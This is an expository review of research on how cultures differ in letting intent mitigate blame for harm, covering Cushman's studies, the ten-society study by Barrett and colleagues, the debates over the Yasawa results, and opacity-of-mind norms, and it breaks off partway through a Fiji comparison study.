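# Cross-cultural variation in how much intent mitigates blame for harm

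## What it means for intent to reduce blame

People judging a harmful act can consider both what happened and what the person was trying to do. Many people in Europe and North America give intent a great deal of weight. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him and the legal penalty is small, whereas both ordinary people and the law consider a hunter who aims at his partner to have done wrong and to deserve punishment. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reviews evidence that people in some other societies judge someone who caused harm through a false belief as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as someone who caused it on purpose. Researchers who compare blame across cultures try to establish how large such differences are and where they come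 from.

Lack of intent is only one of several excuses for harm. Suppose a man strikes another man in the face in a crowded place. He may do it deliberately, because he wants to hurt him. He may trip and hit the other man by accident, causing a harm he neither wanted nor expected. He may hit the man because he wrongly thinks the man is attacking his own son, when the two are only playing. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, a deliberate act based on a false belief. Or he may knock the man aside to reach water during a fire, which is necessity, a deliberate harm done to prevent a greater one. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented stories like these to people in ten societies.

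A reader brought up with Western law will probably say that the blame should be lowered almost entirely for the accident, largely or entirely for the fire, and a good deal for the mistaken father if his belief was reasonable. But the three excuses have different grounds. The man who trips doesn't intend to strike anyone. The man at the fire intends the blow and understands the situation, but he has a good reason for it. The father also intends the blow, and his reason would have been a good one if his belief had been true. Saxe, in *Moral status of accidents* (2016), adds that the father probably should have known that the fight was a game. So someone could consistently excuse the man at the fire and condemn the other two, on the ground that people have a duty to watch their step and to check what is happening before they hit someone.

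Western legal systems consider intent in some areas of law and disregard it in others. Much criminal law requires *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, for conviction. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), courts usually punish intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness, punish recklessness more than negligence, and leave accidents unpunished. Strict liability holds people answerable for the harm they cause whatever their state of mind. English law applies it to driving while intoxicated, and contract law generally applies it to breaches of contract. Many jurisdictions that once excused a dog's owner for the first bite now hold the owner responsible for that one too. Lawmakers defend such rules partly on the grounds that states of mind are hard to prove and that the rules put the burden of care on whoever can best prevent the harm. Laws more often require a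 guilty mind where the penalty is severe, though in some American jurisdictions even felony murder has strict-liability elements.

### Measuring the discount

To find out how much weight people give to intent, researchers vary intent and outcome separately. This produces four kinds of story.

| | No harm occurs | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent means no harm** | No violation | Accident |
| **Agent means harm** | Failed attempt | Deliberate harm |

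Someone who looks only at intent and someone who looks only at outcome will agree about the "no violation" and "deliberate harm" cells, so we learn little from those cells. They will disagree about the other two, because the first condemns the failed attempt and excuses the accident, while the second does the reverse. Developmental psychologists have long used this contrast. Saxe reports that four-year-olds in Europe and North America call a boy who trips on a rock and knocks a girl down naughtier than a boy who tries to hit her and misses. Children don't clearly say that the boy who missed was naughty because he meant harm until they are about seven.

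The accident cell gives a simple measure, the intent discount. It is the share of the condemnation of a deliberate harm that disappears when the same harm is accidental. If B is the condemnation that people express, then

d = (B_deliberate − B_accident) / (B_deliberate − B_no violation)

Suppose people in a town rate acts from 1 (not at all bad) to 7 (very bad). They give the non-violation 1, the accident 3, the failed attempt 5 and the deliberate harm 7. Then d = (7 − 3) / (7 − 1), or about 0.67, which means the accident draws two thirds less condemnation than the deliberate harm. If d were 0, people would condemn both equally, and if it were 1, they would rate the accident no worse than the non-violation.

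The division matters because people in different places use rating scales differently. If people in a second town avoid the ends of the scale, they might give the same three acts 3, 4 and 6. The raw gap between deliberate and accidental harm is now 2 points instead of 4, so they seem to give intent half as much weight, yet d is still 0.67. The measure is unreliable when people hardly condemn even the deliberate act, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also be used for mistakes and necessity by substituting their ratings for the accident's. For necessity, d can exceed 1, because people may think a man who knocks someone aside to reach a fire deserves praise.

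Failed attempts can be used to test whether intent and outcome add separately to condemnation. If bad intent adds an amount *i* and a bad outcome adds an amount *o*, then d equals *i* / (*i* + *o*), and a failed attempt should draw that same share of the condemnation of a deliberate harm. It does in the first town, where (5 − 1) / (7 − 1) is also 0.67. If people there had given the failed attempt only a 2, the additive model would be wrong, and it would be more accurate to say that they care about bad intent mainly when it leads to harm. A study of accidents alone could not distinguish these two cases.

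### Wrongness, blame and punishment

"Condemnation" can mean judging how wrong an act was or how much punishment it deserves. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drink at the same bar in Massachusetts and then lose control of their cars on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a fine of $250. Peter hits a child playing in the snow and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their conduct seems equally wrong, yet few people would want to give them the same sentence.

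Cushman tested that intuition by showing short invented stories to visitors to a research website. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The versions differ in whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. There were eight such settings, each with eight versions, making 64 stories. Separate groups of 160 people answered different questions about them. The table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

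| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the act? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Judgements of wrongness depended almost wholly on Jenny's state of mind, while judgements of blame and punishment also depended on the burn. Cushman did not calculate intent discounts, but they can be roughly estimated from his percentages because the effects were very nearly additive and the size of an effect is proportional to the square root of the variation it explains. The estimated d is about 0.88 for wrongness, 0.69 for blame and 0.72 for punishment, so these people had no single intent discount. Comparing punishment ratings from one country with wrongness ratings from another would therefore produce an apparent cultural difference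 even if the two populations thought alike.

Cushman proposes that two processes produce moral judgements. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the mental states behind it. Only the second determines whether they judge an act wrong, but the two compete to determine blame and punishment. His best evidence for this competition comes from a story about a failed attempt at murder. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other he dies because the salad contains hazelnuts, which he is allergic to. The runner does and intends the same thing in both, yet 34.5 per cent of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, against 19.5 per cent when the rival was unharmed. In a second sample the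 figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". He suggests that a death makes people look for its cause, and because the runner didn't cause it, some never consider his motives. The effect was large in both samples, but it rests on a single pair of stories, and Cushman asks for replication with others.

### Outcome or negligence?

A rival account explains much of the apparent effect of outcomes without a separate causal process. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that people judge an accident mostly by how careless the agent was. If the story does not include this information, they tend to assume carelessness, and they assume more of it when the outcome is worse. Jenny's story does not mention precautions. A participant who learns that her partner's hand was burned may reasonably think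 that Jenny should have asked the teacher about the risk or told her partner to wear gloves. The participant then blames Jenny for that omission, and the researcher records the blame as an effect of outcome.

There is good evidence that people assume negligence when they are told nothing about a person's care, and that a bad outcome makes the person seem more negligent. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, used a story about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves that conceals either sticks or two children. Participants who were told nothing about her care rated her as negligent as those who were told she was negligent. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes; one child drowns and the other is unharmed. People who read only one of the stories judged the unlucky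 mother more harshly because they thought she was more negligent, and they thought so because an accident now seemed more likely. Among people who read both stories, the great majority found the mothers equally blameworthy.

Punishment is the exception. Nobes and colleagues asked 241 people, mostly British or American, about a man who comes home, hears an intruder upstairs and confronts him with a gun, a bat or no weapon. The intruder is either a burglar who runs off unharmed or a family friend who dies. Punishment ratings rose by 0.44 points on an eleven-point scale for each extra point of perceived outcome severity, and by 0.24 points after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence, causal responsibility and intention. Blame ratings rose by 0.35 points before those controls and 0.07 after, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most participants punished severely only if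 the friend had died and they thought the man had been negligent.

On this evidence, Cushman was right that outcomes affect punishment in their own right, but probably wrong that they affect blame in the same way. Some doubt remains about which judgment comes first. Other psychologists hold that observers condemn the agent and then describe the agent as careless to justify the condemnation, and correlations between the ratings cannot rule this out.

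The dispute matters for comparisons between societies. A low intent discount may mean that people disregard what the agent had in mind. It may equally mean that they expect everyone to take great care and see tripping in a crowd as a failure to do so, or that they are unwilling to guess aloud at other people's thoughts (a norm anthropologists call opacity of mind). Nobes and colleagues make this point about the cross-cultural studies themselves, whose story of a man who trips and strikes a seated guest includes no information about whether he was looking where he was going.

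### Two forms of the moral intent hypothesis

The moral intent hypothesis is the claim that people everywhere consider an agent's reasons when they judge an act. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In the strong form, people in every society take reasons into account in most kinds of moral judgement, especially judgements of harm. Intentional harms should then be judged worse than accidental ones more or less everywhere, with d well above zero. In the weak form, reasons affect moral judgement in every society, but how much they do, and for which acts and excuses, may vary. A society where d is zero for theft and for poisoning would count against the strong form, but it would be compatible with the weak form if people there accepted, say, self-defence as an excuse for hitting someone.

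Until about a decade ago, nearly all the evidence came from populations that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Both forms of the hypothesis predict a large reduction in blame for most harms there, so more studies of Americans could not distinguish between them. Saxe describes ten-month-olds who reach for a puppet that was unknowingly unhelpful but not for one that was knowingly unhelpful, and argues that some sensitivity to intention appears before culture could have had much influence. But these infants also had WEIRD families, and parents and teachers in those societies coach older children to consider intent, for example by telling a girl whose brother has knocked her over that he didn't see her and that it was an accident. Saxe therefore takes seriously the possibility that judging by intent is a cultural invention like counting, which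 some societies developed and others did not, but argues that the evidence as a whole is against it.

Adding more industrial countries would have helped less than it seems, because moral and legal ideas have spread between large societies in recent history, so agreement among them may reflect borrowing. Theory does not settle the question either. Barrett and Saxe point to evolutionary models in which cooperation remains stable when people reward and punish one another only for visible actions and their results. A test needed societies at some distance from that shared legal and moral history, and according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody had yet run one in a small-scale non-Western society.

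## The same stories of harm judged in ten societies

Barrett and colleagues carried out that test in ten societies on six continents. In eight of them, people live in small communities and mostly hunt, herd, fish or grow their own food. The other two, which are Western, are Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a farming village in the mountains of Ukraine. The researchers wrote one set of short stories, translated them into nine languages and asked 322 adults to judge the man in each story.

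Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) later reanalysed the answers in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* to see whether kinship could explain them. They describe the samples as follows.

| Society | Where | Livelihood | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Tanzania | Hunting and gathering | 29 |
| Himba | Namibia | Herding | 24 |
| Karo Batak | Indonesia | Small-scale farming | 31 |
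| Los Angeles | United States | Urban | 39 |
| Martu | Australia | Hunting and gardening | 18 |
| Shuar | Ecuador | Hunting and gardening | 35 |
| Storozhnitsa | Ukraine | Farming | 28 |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | Gardening | 20 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | Hunting and gardening | 32 |
| Yasawa | Fiji | Fishing and gardening | 66 |

### The stories and the questions

The first set of stories covers four kinds of wrongdoing. A man strikes someone in the face, takes someone's bag, puts insecticide in the community's water, or eats a food the community disapproves of. The food differed from place to place, for example dog meat in Los Angeles and snake among the Hadza.

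Each story had four versions. In two, the participant learns whether the man acted deliberately. For example, he strikes the other man on purpose, or he trips and hits him. The other two versions leave out his intention but give him a motive for or against the act. The bag he takes contains expensive jewellery or cheap lettuce, and the man he strikes is someone he has quarrelled with or someone he hopes to impress.

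That makes sixteen stories. Each participant heard four, one for each kind of wrongdoing, each in a different version. Nobody judged both the deliberate and the accidental theft, so the researchers had to compare different people's answers. They found that the two manipulations had similar effects and merged the deliberate and motivated versions into "high intent" and the other two into "low intent". If the split was even, about 33 Yasawans, 12 Himba and 9 Martu heard a high-intent theft, and as many heard a low-intent one. Without the merger, the groups would be half that size. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about averages over all four kinds of wrongdoing than about how one small society judged one story.

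The low-intent stories are also a mixed group. Only the man who trips has an accident in the strict sense. The man who picks up the wrong bag and the man who thinks the insecticide is safe are making mistakes of fact. The man who takes a bag of lettuce may have meant to steal it, since the story doesn't specify his intention. No story included a failed attempt or had a harmless version, so nobody can use these data to calculate a full intent discount or check whether intent and outcome add separately to blame.

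After each story, participants answered six questions on five-point scales. Three were moral questions about how good or bad the man's action was, whether people should reward or punish him, and whether others who found out would think he was a good or bad person. The researchers scored these answers from +2 (very bad) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (very good). The other three were manipulation checks, which show whether participants understood the story as the researchers meant it. These covered whether the man acted on purpose, how the event affected the victim, and whether the victim was pleased or angry.

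The three moral ratings varied together, and separately from the checks. According to Curtin and colleagues, a single dimension accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in the moral ratings, and Barrett and colleagues analysed them jointly. Pooling the ratings makes it hard to see whether people weighed outcomes more heavily for punishment than for wrongness, as Cushman's participants had.

### How much intent mattered

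Across all societies and stories, high intent multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgement by about 5. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose one person in five calls the low-intent version of an act "very bad", which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 5 gives 5 to 4, so about 56 per cent would call the high-intent version "very bad". In this example, an odds ratio of 5 makes the harsher answer a little under three times as likely, rather than five times.

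The ratio was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for eating the wrong food. From the same starting point of 20 per cent, the share who call the high-intent act "very bad" would rise to 83 per cent for theft, 64 per cent for poisoning and only 27 per cent for food. The food effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants rated the poisoning as the worst of the four acts, both morally and for the victims, but intent still had a large effect on how they judged it, so a severe outcome does not by itself stop people from considering what the man meant.

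Intent mattered most in the two Western societies. Curtin and colleagues put the average gap between high-intent and low-intent acts at 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga and 0.08 on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba. The Yasawan result is stronger evidence that there is no effect, because the estimate is close to zero and comes from the largest sample in the study. The Himba result is weak evidence because the sample was only 24 people.

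The answers about particular stories are more vivid than the averages but less reliable. Saxe notes that Himba adults thought taking the bag by mistake or without a motive was almost as bad as taking it with both intent and motive. The Sursurunga thought it deserved the same punishment either way. In the theft and poisoning stories, the Hadza, Himba and Yasawans gave intent little or no weight, while people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa gave it a great deal.

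These results count against the strong form of the moral intent hypothesis. The evidence is better on mistakes of fact than on pure accidents, because the theft and poisoning stories are about false beliefs and only the blow to the face involves a real accident. On the researchers' measure of how much the effect of intent varied between societies, theft scored 1.54, poisoning 0.50, and the blow to the face 0.45.

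Societies differed least on food, which scored 0.00. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work in Western countries had found that intent matters less for violations of purity, such as eating forbidden food, than for harm. If the moral intent hypothesis holds least firmly for food, societies might be expected to differ most on it. Part of the reason they didn't may be that many participants saw little to condemn. Angelenos rated eating dog as roughly neutral whether or not the man knew what it was, and a lack of intent can't reduce blame that nobody assigns. The Hadza, however, did think it bad to eat snake, knowingly or by mistake.

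The statistical model also estimates how much the answers varied by society, story and person, where 0 means no variation. These are the results for the first set.

| What varied | Variance |
|---|---|
| General harshness, from society to society | 1.05 |
| General harshness, from story to story | 0.85 |
| General harshness, from person to person | 0.81 |
| How bad each story seemed, from society to society | 0.64 |
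| Weight of intent, from society to society | 0.26 |
| Weight of intent, from story to story | 0.25 |

The fourth row shows how much societies disagreed about which acts were worst, regardless of intent. One society might be severe about food and lenient about theft, for example, and another the reverse. Only the last two rows concern intent, and they are almost equal. The odds ratio of 5 is an average. If 0.26 is the variance of the intent effect between societies, a society one standard deviation below that average would have a ratio of about 3, and one a standard deviation above it a ratio of about 8. Changing the story would move the ratio by about as much. It is disputed whether these figures describe whole societies or particular situations.

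Barrett and colleagues offer only conjectures about the differences, which they did not set out to explain. Large societies may have developed more elaborate rules about people's reasons because third parties there often have to settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence. Where people blame illness and death on the envy of witches, they might avoid attributing bad feelings to others because doing so can start cycles of revenge. The differences may also be accidents of history. The researchers think the Western pattern may have developed within the last few millennia, which is plausible but hard to test with only two Western societies in the sample. City life does not seem to be the most important factor, since the effect of intent was larger in a Ukrainian village than in Los Angeles.

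### Which excuses people accepted

In every story in the second set, one man strikes another. The stories differ only in his reason for doing so.

| The man's situation | How people judged him |
|---|---|
| Self-defence: the other man is attacking him | Near neutral almost everywhere, praiseworthy in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
| Necessity: he needs to reach a bucket to put out a fire | Near neutral almost everywhere, praiseworthy in Storozhnitsa |
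| Mistake of fact: he thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the two are playing | Strong excuse in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
| Insanity: he has a history of mental illness | Strong excuse in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
| Different moral beliefs: he thinks it admirable to hit a weak man to toughen him up | No excuse anywhere |

A sixth version, in which he strikes the man deliberately and has no excuse, served as the comparison.

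Judgements varied much more with the excuse than with the society. The variance between excuses was 3.13, compared with 0.73 for differences between societies in how they treated particular excuses and 0.37 for differences in their general harshness. The odds of a harsher judgement were 25 times higher for the other four versions than for self-defence and necessity. The Yasawans, who had given no weight to intent in the first set of stories, also accepted self-defence and necessity.

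This is the main support for the weak form of the hypothesis. Barrett and colleagues write that people in all ten societies accepted these two excuses. But Curtin and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, report that nobody collected answers to these stories from the Himba, so the finding covers nine societies. For the Himba, the weak form depends on the first set of stories, where they gave intent some weight in at least one story, though the overall effect was not significant. For the Yasawans, it depends on the second set. There is therefore little evidence for the weak form from the two groups that gave intent the least weight, and it comes from a different set of stories for each group.

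The design of the second set also complicates comparisons between excuses, because each participant heard only three of the six versions. Curtin and colleagues note that only the 147 people who judged self-defence and necessity also judged the deliberate blow, so the other half of the sample judged mistake, insanity and different beliefs. When Barrett and colleagues report that a mistake was no excuse on Yasawa, they are comparing two separate groups of about 33 people each. The contrast between necessity and mistake is also between separate groups. That contrast is unlikely to be an artefact, since the same ranking appears in so many places, but in a single small society the two groups could differ considerably by chance.

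The study's most uniform finding is that people did not excuse harm because the person who caused it believed it was right. In the story, a man hits someone weak to toughen him up, and he may sincerely expect his victim to benefit. Even people in Los Angeles, who excuse an honest mistake about whether a fight is real, did not excuse his belief that it is right to hit the weak. Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign that at least a weak form of moral objectivism may be nearly universal, meaning that people think an act can be wrong even if the person who does it sincerely believes it is right. That seems a fair reading, though it is based on only one story. The victim's weakness may make the blow seem worse, and the community in the story already rejects the man's view, so he must know that others disagree. People might have been more sympathetic to a newcomer raised with different customs.

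### Does a mistake have to be taken on trust?

Necessity excuses a blow in many places, while a mistake often doesn't, perhaps because bystanders can check whether the necessity was real. Everyone in a market can see a fire or a knife, but when a man says he believed his son was in danger, his neighbours have to take his word for it, and he has an obvious reason to lie.

Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, argues that people who don't trust one another may be wise to give little weight to claims that a harm was accidental, because a wrongdoer can always make it look that way, either when he does it or when he explains it afterwards. Mercier borrows an example from *The Godfather*, in which Vito Corleone gives the heads of the rival families no reason to stage an accident by telling them that he will blame some of them even if a bolt of lightning kills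 his son.

Some ethnographic evidence supports this. Barrett and Saxe discuss the anthropologist Rumsey's work with the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, who say that nobody can know another person's mind. In transcripts of their legal disputes, speakers argued that only God could know why someone had committed an offence. Rumsey concludes that the Ku Waru care about motives but distrust what people say about their own.

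The explanation fits the broad ranking of excuses, but it fits the details less well. The participants did not have to decide whether to believe the father, because the narrator told them he was mistaken. They might still have applied a rule from real disputes, where such claims are doubtful, but then they were following the rule rather than doubting the father.

The man who trips is a more serious problem for the theory. Tripping is about as visible as a fire, yet it was no excuse on Yasawa. The mentally ill man also fits the theory poorly, because people in a small community would normally know his history. They would not be relying on his word alone, though his history doesn't prove that he was ill when he struck the blow. The theory also can't explain why Angelenos, who readily accept a sincere mistake of fact, didn't blame the man with unusual moral beliefs any less for being sincere.

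The distinction in criminal law between justifications and excuses fits the pattern better. A harmful act is justified if it was the right thing to do in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person was not to blame. Self-defence and necessity are normally justifications, while tripping, insanity and false belief are excuses. In these data, people accepted the justifications almost everywhere and differed mainly over the excuses. This would make sense if people in some societies think that anyone who does something wrong should answer for it, whatever their state of mind, but still distinguish between right and wrong uses of force.

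Saxe's point that the father should have known the fight was a game offers a different explanation. A duty to take care would also count against the man who trips, but not against the mentally ill man, because someone with a delusion is unable to check whether it is true. The study included no question about how careful anyone had been, so it can't rule this explanation out. Barrett and Saxe suggest that similar reasoning may have influenced judgements of the poisoning. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put any unfamiliar substance into it, even one that a man sincerely believes to be harmless.

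In the fire story, someone else has put the fire out by the time the man reaches it, so he has knocked a person down for nothing. People in all nine societies were still lenient, though anyone judging purely by results would condemn him. Saxe argues from this, and from the contrast with the mistaken father, that even Yasawans make subtle use of what a person believes and knows. The leniency is strong evidence that people weren't judging by results alone. It is weaker evidence that they considered the man's beliefs, because a participant could excuse him simply because there was a fire. To separate visibility from justification, researchers would need one story with a fire that only the striker could see and another with a false belief that every bystander shared, and the ten-society study had neither.

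### What the Yasawans meant

Much of the argument about this study concerns the 66 people on Yasawa, because they came closest to ignoring intent. Three scholars have each explained the islanders' answers differently.

Mercier checked the study's supplement for the results of each question and found that Yasawans did distinguish by intent. They tended to rate more intentional acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but they expected a man's reputation to suffer more when his act was *less* intentional. These opposite tendencies cancel out when researchers pool the ratings, so people who notice intent would seem to ignore it. Mercier wonders whether Yasawans value competence more than kindness, so that a man who blunders loses more standing than one who knew what he was doing.

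If Mercier is right, the most quoted finding of the study is partly a product of averaging. Barrett and colleagues pooled the ratings because they were closely correlated across the whole sample, but there could still be a reversal in one society. A better reply to Mercier is that the differences were small. A strong tendency to punish deliberate acts more would be a finding in itself, and nobody has reported one on Yasawa. Chance would often produce a slight tendency in one direction for two questions and in the other direction for the third. The reputation question is also about what other people will think, so a Yasawan could predict that neighbours will think badly of a clumsy man without agreeing with them.

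In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber points out that Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act in the first set, from eating the wrong food to poisoning the water. He reasonably finds it more plausible that they considered it proper to point to the middle of the scale than that they thought all these acts equally bad. If so, their answers would reflect good manners towards researchers.

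Two other results count against Sperber's suspicion. Saxe reports that when the researchers asked Yasawans directly whether the man had acted on purpose or by accident, they answered clearly and correctly. That question also had a five-point scale, so they were not pointing to the middle out of habit. In the second set, their moral ratings were more lenient for self-defence and necessity than for a deliberate blow. They probably understood the format too, since Curtin and colleagues report that Yasawans most often have nine years of schooling, while the Hadza and Himba rarely have more than two or three. A narrower version of the suspicion remains possible, because Yasawans may have understood everything and still thought it improper to judge the man who took the bag or poisoned the water strongly either way.

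Saxe's explanation is similar. Yasawa, like other parts of the Pacific, has a norm of opacity of mind, which discourages speculation about other people's thoughts. Barrett and colleagues also mention this norm as a possible influence. Yasawans might privately think less badly of the man who trips but not say so to a researcher. Their answers would then be evidence only about public judgement.

A norm against speculating about other people's minds doesn't explain very convincingly why these participants left the man's intention out of their moral ratings during the interview. The norm should have made them reluctant to discuss his intention at all, yet they were willing to tell the researchers whether he had acted on purpose. If they didn't consider this speculation, because they had already heard his intention in the story, then the norm gave them no reason to leave it out of their ratings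 either. Opacity of mind may still be part of the explanation, if people who grow up with such a norm get out of the habit of letting intentions decide what they say about an act.

Saxe also warns Western readers against assuming that people who disregard intent have failed to learn something. Westerners may instead lack a skill, the ability to resist judging an act by its intention. A boy who is blamed whenever he knocks his sister over, even by accident, will probably learn to look where he is going.

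### Whether people everywhere answered the same question

Sperber's other objections apply to all ten societies. He doubts that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" translate closely enough to justify comparing the answers as numbers. He also complains that the researchers never discuss what counts as moral in each place. In the discussion under his post, Thom Scott-Phillips accepts that people in different places answered the questions differently. But he asks how the researchers can claim that moral judgements themselves vary if they admit that some or all of the difference may come from how people interpreted the stories.

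Barrett replied in the same discussion. An experienced ethnographer worked at each site and helped design the stories, translate them, and translate them back, which makes gross misunderstandings unlikely. As evidence that the answers were moral judgments, Barrett points out that the three ratings moved together. When participants called an act very bad, they also tended to say that the man deserved punishment and that others would think badly of him. Someone who calls a tin of tuna bad doesn't want to punish it or think worse of it. The wording was therefore good enough to pick out condemnation of a person in ordinary language, which Barrett says was the team's only aim.

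I think this answers the objection about the word "moral" but not the one about interpretation. Back-translation can show that a sentence about a stranger's bag means the same in two languages, but not that people in two places think of a stranger's bag in the same way. Sperber's best example is the theft story, which takes place among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier research there by Rita McNamara, Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich found that villagers think it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from people they know, and that they customarily share goods according to need. A Yasawan who is lenient about a deliberate theft from a stranger may be expressing a view about strangers and property that has little to do with intent.

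This is a problem for the theft story, which contributed more than any other story to the differences between societies. It is less of a problem for the other stories. Sperber's example doesn't explain why Yasawans were equally unmoved by intent when a man poisoned the community's water or hit someone in the face, and the results for the Himba and the Hadza would need separate explanations.

Sperber also objects that the study treats a disgusting food and a forbidden one as the same thing, and both as moral matters. Barrett's position is stronger here, because the participants themselves judged how bad the eating was. The team asked each ethnographer to choose a food that the community frowned on, but in most places people didn't take eating it very seriously. That makes the food story a weak test of how intent affects judgements of purity.

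Sperber wanted a different kind of project, in which anthropologists in each society would first find out, from fieldwork and from experiments designed for that place, which harms people judge differently when they are accidental and which they don't. Comparison would come afterwards and would be mostly qualitative. Barrett accepts that such work is needed but thinks the standardised study had to come first, since without it nobody would have known which differences to explain. Any design involves a trade-off between fitting the stories to each village and keeping them the same across villages.

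Barrett describes the result more cautiously, as the answers people give to these questions in these ten places. That claim is narrower than the original article's title suggests, but it is not trivial. The researchers changed one detail at a time within each society, so a poor translation of "bad" would affect the accidental and deliberate versions alike and could not easily make the gap between them large in Ukraine and absent in Fiji. Different ideas about what a careful person does with a bag or a well could produce that pattern. The team also asked participants to explain their judgements in their own words, which may provide some evidence on this point, but in 2016 Barrett said those explanations had not yet been analysed.

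## Accidents and failed attempts judged by two communities in Fiji

The Yasawans, who gave intent almost no weight in the ten-society study, have a norm against speculating about what other people think. Such a norm might lead people to judge an act by its results. But Yasawans also differ from Angelenos and Ukrainians in many other ways, and the study could not show which difference mattered. In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) therefore compared Yasawans with another Fijian community without such a norm. They also included failed attempts, which the ten-society study's stories had left out.

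### Opacity of mind

Anthropologists have described such norms in many parts of the Pacific, among Maya in Mexico and among Inuit in the Arctic. Robbins and Rumsey (2008), in the *Introduction* to a set of papers on the subject, described a doctrine of the opacity of other minds. Mayer (2012), in *Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa*, quotes their definition: people say it is "impossible or at least extremely difficult" to know what others think or feel.

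Samoan title-holders condemn lying as a breach of trust, but Duranti (2014), in *The avoidance of intentional discourse*, found that they seldom discuss what the liar was trying to achieve. If they give a reason, it is usually a stock one such as drunkenness, whether or not there is evidence of drinking. Samoans generally interpret an action by its effects on relationships and on the public standing of groups and offices.

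The feeling behind such norms can be strong. Mayer recounts that when Robbins asked the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea what somebody else was thinking, they reacted with something close to fear or disgust, as if he had asked them to spy on a person doing something shameful. The Urapmin had converted to Protestant Christianity and were expected to confess aloud, and they told of people who nearly killed themselves from shame after their sins became public. Robbins argues that confession would have been less of an ordeal if the Urapmin had been used to speaking sincerely and reading one another's intentions. Mayer points out that the stories are mostly about the shame of having one's own mind revealed. People could feel that shame and still privately guess a good deal about what others were thinking.

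People may also have different reasons for calling minds opaque. According to *Think Twice*, a study of how the Korowai language of West Papua expresses inner states, Korowai speakers who say this are expressing a fear that other people are dangerously unpredictable and a respect for their freedom to act as they choose, rather than a theory of knowledge.

Mayer distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of opacity claims. On the strong reading, people in these societies cannot know one another's minds, because of either a cognitive deficit or extreme social constraints. On the weak reading, they can and do work out what others want and believe, at least in some contexts, even if they say otherwise. Mayer reviewed reports from ten societies and found no anthropologist who defended the strong reading. Duranti (2014), in *Opacity of other minds*, likewise says anthropologists treated the ability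 to read minds as universal and looked for differences in how willing people are to guess at thoughts and feelings.

On the weak reading, the norm could still affect blame. People who seldom talk about intentions may be slower to think of them when judging an act. They may also consider intentions without mentioning them, or refuse to believe what a wrongdoer says about his own. McNamara and colleagues set out to test the first possibility.

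### Why Fiji is a useful place to test the norm

Indigenous Fijians call themselves iTaukei. On Yasawa they live in villages of about 70 to 150 adults under a hereditary chief, and they fish, garden, share food and build houses with their relatives. They regard a person's thoughts as private and not a proper subject of conversation. Indo-Fijians are mostly descended from labourers whom the British began bringing from India in 1879. Most of those in the study lived in Lovu, a village near the city of Lautoka on Fiji's main island.

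Psychologists often explain a weak interest in intent by collectivism, the tendency to see a person mainly through relationships and duties to others. Both Fijian communities are collectivist in this sense, since they rely on kin in hard times and expect people to respect a social hierarchy. But Indo-Fijians have no opacity norm, and their hierarchy depends partly on people's reputation for goodness, which gives them a reason to pay close attention to what others are thinking.

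The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions. If collectivism reduces the weight of intent, both Fijian groups should judge bad intentions more mildly than North Americans do. If the opacity norm reduces it, only the Yasawans should. National law can't explain a difference between the two communities, because both live under the same government.

Differences between the communities other than the opacity norm could also explain the results. Yasawans are Protestants who fish and garden, while most Indo-Fijians are Hindu or Muslim, and most earn wages or grow sugar cane. Yasawans also live on a small island where it is hard to move away from a neighbour after a quarrel, and McNamara and colleagues suggest that this may be why an opacity norm develops. The researchers treated the norm as a property of each community, so they could not check whether the Yasawans who held it most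 firmly also cared least about intent.

### How the groups judged the stories

In 2012 and 2013 the researchers questioned 151 Yasawans, 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 North Americans (203 Canadian students and 358 American adults who took part online). Each participant judged four stories, drawn from six kinds of wrongdoing. Four kinds came from the ten-society study, and the researchers added broken social taboos and failures to cooperate. In the stories about forbidden food, the food was shark for the Yasawans, meat eaten by a vegetarian for the Indo-Fijians, and pork eaten by a man who keeps kosher for the North Americans.

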